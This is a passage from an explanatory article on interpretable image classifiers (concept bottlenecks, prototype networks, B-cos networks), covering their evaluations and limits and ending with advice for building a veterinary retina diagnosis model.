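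In a last test, they blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. The embedding model's concept scores fell by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and blurring a random area lowered them half as much. Yet blurring the part the concept refers to changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. Someone relying on the concept scores would have seen almost no sign of why the prediction changed.

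### Is leakage always bad?

Some researchers defend leakage. According to Saralajew and colleagues, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that if the list of concepts is incomplete, a model may need some leakage to be both accurate and open to correction, as long as the leakage is properly localised. Debole and colleagues note that in some settings leakage has made models respond better to corrections.

The defence is partly right, because a list of concepts is nearly always incomplete. A vet who lists six signs of detachment may miss a seventh that the backbone can detect, and a strict bottleneck would discard that information. But it doesn't belong in a score labelled "fold". It would be more honest to give the final layer a separate input marked "other" and report how much accuracy depends on it. The user could then see when a diagnosis depends mainly on information that none of the named concepts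 covers.

Another approach is to take the concepts from the backbone itself. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) train a sparse autoencoder on a frozen backbone's activations. They also train an ordinary black-box head, called the teacher. They then build a small bottleneck by adding one latent at a time, each chosen to explain cases where the bottleneck and the teacher still disagree. The bottleneck's accuracy stayed close to the teacher's, and people only have to name a few dozen latents instead of thousands.

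For the retina model, this could be a practical way to find shortcuts. The procedure selects latents that help to imitate the teacher, so if the teacher relies on a camera's colour cast, the list may well include a latent for it. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check the names, and warn that a model may rely on a well-named concept for the wrong reason.

### Prototype networks

*Prototype networks* compare parts of a new image with parts of training images, on the principle that "this looks like that". Rudin helped to develop ProtoPNet, the first popular version. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, describe how it works:

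1. A backbone, often pre-trained, turns the image into a grid of vectors, one for each region.
2. The model stores a set of prototype vectors, several for each class. It compares each prototype *p* with every vector *z* in the grid, using the score log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where *d* is the distance between *z* and *p* and ε is a small constant.
3. It keeps the highest score for each prototype.
4. A linear layer adds up the weighted scores to give a total for each class.

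If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 1 scores 0.69, and a squared distance of 9 scores 0.11. A few close matches can therefore dominate the decision. During training, the procedure replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from a training image of the same class, so each prototype corresponds to a real image patch that a person can look at.

The resulting explanation is easy to understand. It might show that a diagnosis of detachment came mostly from the similarity between one region of this retina and a region of an earlier dog's retina, and the weighted similarity scores add up to the model's actual output. But the model compares activation vectors, so two patches that look alike to a vet can have very different vectors, or the reverse. Displaying a prototype also requires a saliency method to trace the match back to the pixels, so part of the explanation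 is post-hoc rather than built into the model.

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested whether a prototype model needs meaningful prototypes to classify accurately. They used ProtoViT, a prototype model built on vision transformers, with three backbones pre-trained on ImageNet. They trained it to recognise the bird species in CUB, replaced every prototype with the most similar patch from a photograph of a car, and then fine-tuned the model. The table gives its accuracy on birds.

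| Backbone | Bird prototypes | Car prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.7% |

One model correctly recognised a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because the bird's eye matched a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of a possible 4.

A likely explanation for this result is that the DeiT-Small model's 2,000 similarity scores, one for each prototype, together preserve most of what the backbone computed about the bird, whatever the prototypes show. The last layer then only has to learn which scores go with which species. The replacement vectors may also be quite close to the originals, since the researchers chose the best match from thousands of photographs. Either way, high accuracy is no evidence that the prototypes are meaningful.

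People can find a resemblance almost anywhere. In a bird classifier with car prototypes, Baniecki and Biecek noticed that one prototype seemed to match black wings with black car doors, but they describe such readings as biased guesses about what the model has learned. Nobody would knowingly deploy that classifier, but the same problem applies to ordinary prototype networks, which do show patches of birds. Since even car prototypes can look plausible, a bird prototype's plausibility is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

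They also attacked PIP-Net, another prototype network, trained to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. They fine-tuned it so that a small patch in a corner of the image would reverse the diagnosis while the explanation stayed nearly the same. With the best backbone, the attack worked on 91% of images and hardly changed accuracy on ordinary images. In a separate check, their PIP-Net models for skin lesions and X-rays accepted about 65% of bird photographs as the kind of image they had been trained on.

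Swapping prototypes would not work on a concept bottleneck with human labels, because people fixed the meaning of a label such as "fold" beforehand. Baniecki and Biecek expect that an attacker would need a subtler method, such as interfering with automatically generated labels.

### B-cos networks

*B-cos networks* do not name any concepts. They change the arithmetic of each layer so that a heat map can account exactly for the output. An ordinary layer multiplies its input *x* by a weight vector *w*. In the standard version, a B-cos layer first scales *w* to length 1, giving ŵ, then computes

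|cos(x, w)|ᴮ⁻¹ (ŵ · x),

where cos(x, w) is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With B = 1 this is an ordinary linear layer. With B = 2, which is the usual choice, a weight vector has to resemble the input to produce a large output.

The input x = (3, 4) has length 5. The weight vector (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 5. With the weight vector (1, 0), the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 instead of 3. For this input, the layer with weights (1, 0) acts like an ordinary layer with weights (0.6, 0).

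This holds for every layer. Once the input is fixed, each layer just multiplies by a matrix, and multiplying all the matrices together gives a single one:

y = W(x)x.

Each pixel's contribution to a class is its weight in W(x) times its value, and the contributions add up exactly to the class score. Unlike Integrated Gradients, this requires no baseline image.

An ordinary ReLU network also reduces exactly to a matrix for any one input, plus a constant from its bias terms, but the matrix usually looks like noise. B-cos networks have no bias terms, and the cosine pushes the weights to resemble the patterns that matter for the task. The result is a colour map that people often find easy to recognise.

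Until recently, this required training a network from scratch. *B-cosification* describes how to convert a pre-trained one. An ordinary network is already a B-cos network with B = 1 and bias terms, so the conversion sets B to 2, deletes the bias terms, and fine-tunes the network on ImageNet to recover its accuracy. The table shows some of the results.

| Network | Original | B-cos from scratch | Converted |
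|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% |
| ViT-B | 75.3% | 74.4% | 75.3% |

Conversion lowered accuracy little or not at all in four of these five networks, but it lowered the strongest one's by 3.6 points. On average, converted networks matched B-cos networks trained from scratch in about a fifth of the training time. Conversion still requires a lot of training, since even the fastest conversions took ten passes through ImageNet, and two of the twelve networks in the study never matched their counterparts.

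In the test that places images of different classes in a grid, the share of the maps' importance that fell on the right image rose from 21% to 88% for ResNet-18. With the bias terms kept, it reached only 47%. Pre-training helped with accuracy and speed, but the readable maps came from the new arithmetic and the fine-tuning, because the same pre-trained weights had given poor maps before these changes.

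The conversion also worked on CLIP, with some loss of accuracy. However, the maps for the similarity between a whole image and a phrase were spread over the picture. The clearest maps explained a version of the image's representation that gave more weight to the regions most similar to the phrase, which is not quite what CLIP normally computes.

An exact map still doesn't show how the network arrived at W(x). In the example with weights (1, 0), the second input gets a weight of zero and contributes nothing to the output of 1.8. But if it rises from 4 to 5, the length of *x* becomes 5.83, the cosine drops to 0.51 and the output falls to 1.54. The map correctly breaks down the sum of 1.8, yet it gives no importance to an input that affects the result. In a deep network, every layer adds this kind of dependence. To find out whether a diagnosis would hold with a different camera, a vet would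 still have to change the colours and run the model again.

Like other heat maps, a B-cos map highlights regions of an image without showing what the network detected in them. The map also depends partly on how the head was trained.

### Which step a person can check

All three designs satisfy part of Rudin's demand, but they make different steps of the decision open to inspection.

| Design | What a person can check | What still depends on unread features |
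|---|---|---|
| Linear head on a frozen backbone | How the channels add up | What each channel responds to |
| Concept bottleneck | How the concepts add up, and whether each one is really in the image | What evidence produced each concept score |
| Prototype network | How the similarities add up, and which training patch each one refers to | Why the model treats two patches as similar |
| B-cos network | How the pixels add up to the score for this image | Why the network gave each pixel that weight |

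The concept bottleneck seems the best choice for the retina model, because it is the only one whose output a vet can check against the photograph. The audit of CUB suggests how to build it. Vets should label each photograph separately and mark only the signs they can see. The final layer should receive scores rounded to 0 or 1, which removes the kind of leakage in the example with four dogs. Rounding alone isn't enough, since a backbone that recognises the clinic could still produce the pattern of signs typical there. The builders should also blur the fold in some photographs and check that the score for "fold" drops. This design may be less accurate than an ordinary head, and the builders should report by how much.

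Rudin's weaker rule suggests one more comparison, which needs no backbone. Vets could record the same signs by hand for all 2,000 photographs, and researchers could fit a short scoring system to their answers. If the scoring system came close to the best pre-trained network's 89%, a clinic with a vet available to record the signs would have little reason to use the network. If it did much worse, the network would be using information the vets had not recorded, and researchers would have to find out whether that information was a sign of disease or a property of the cameras.
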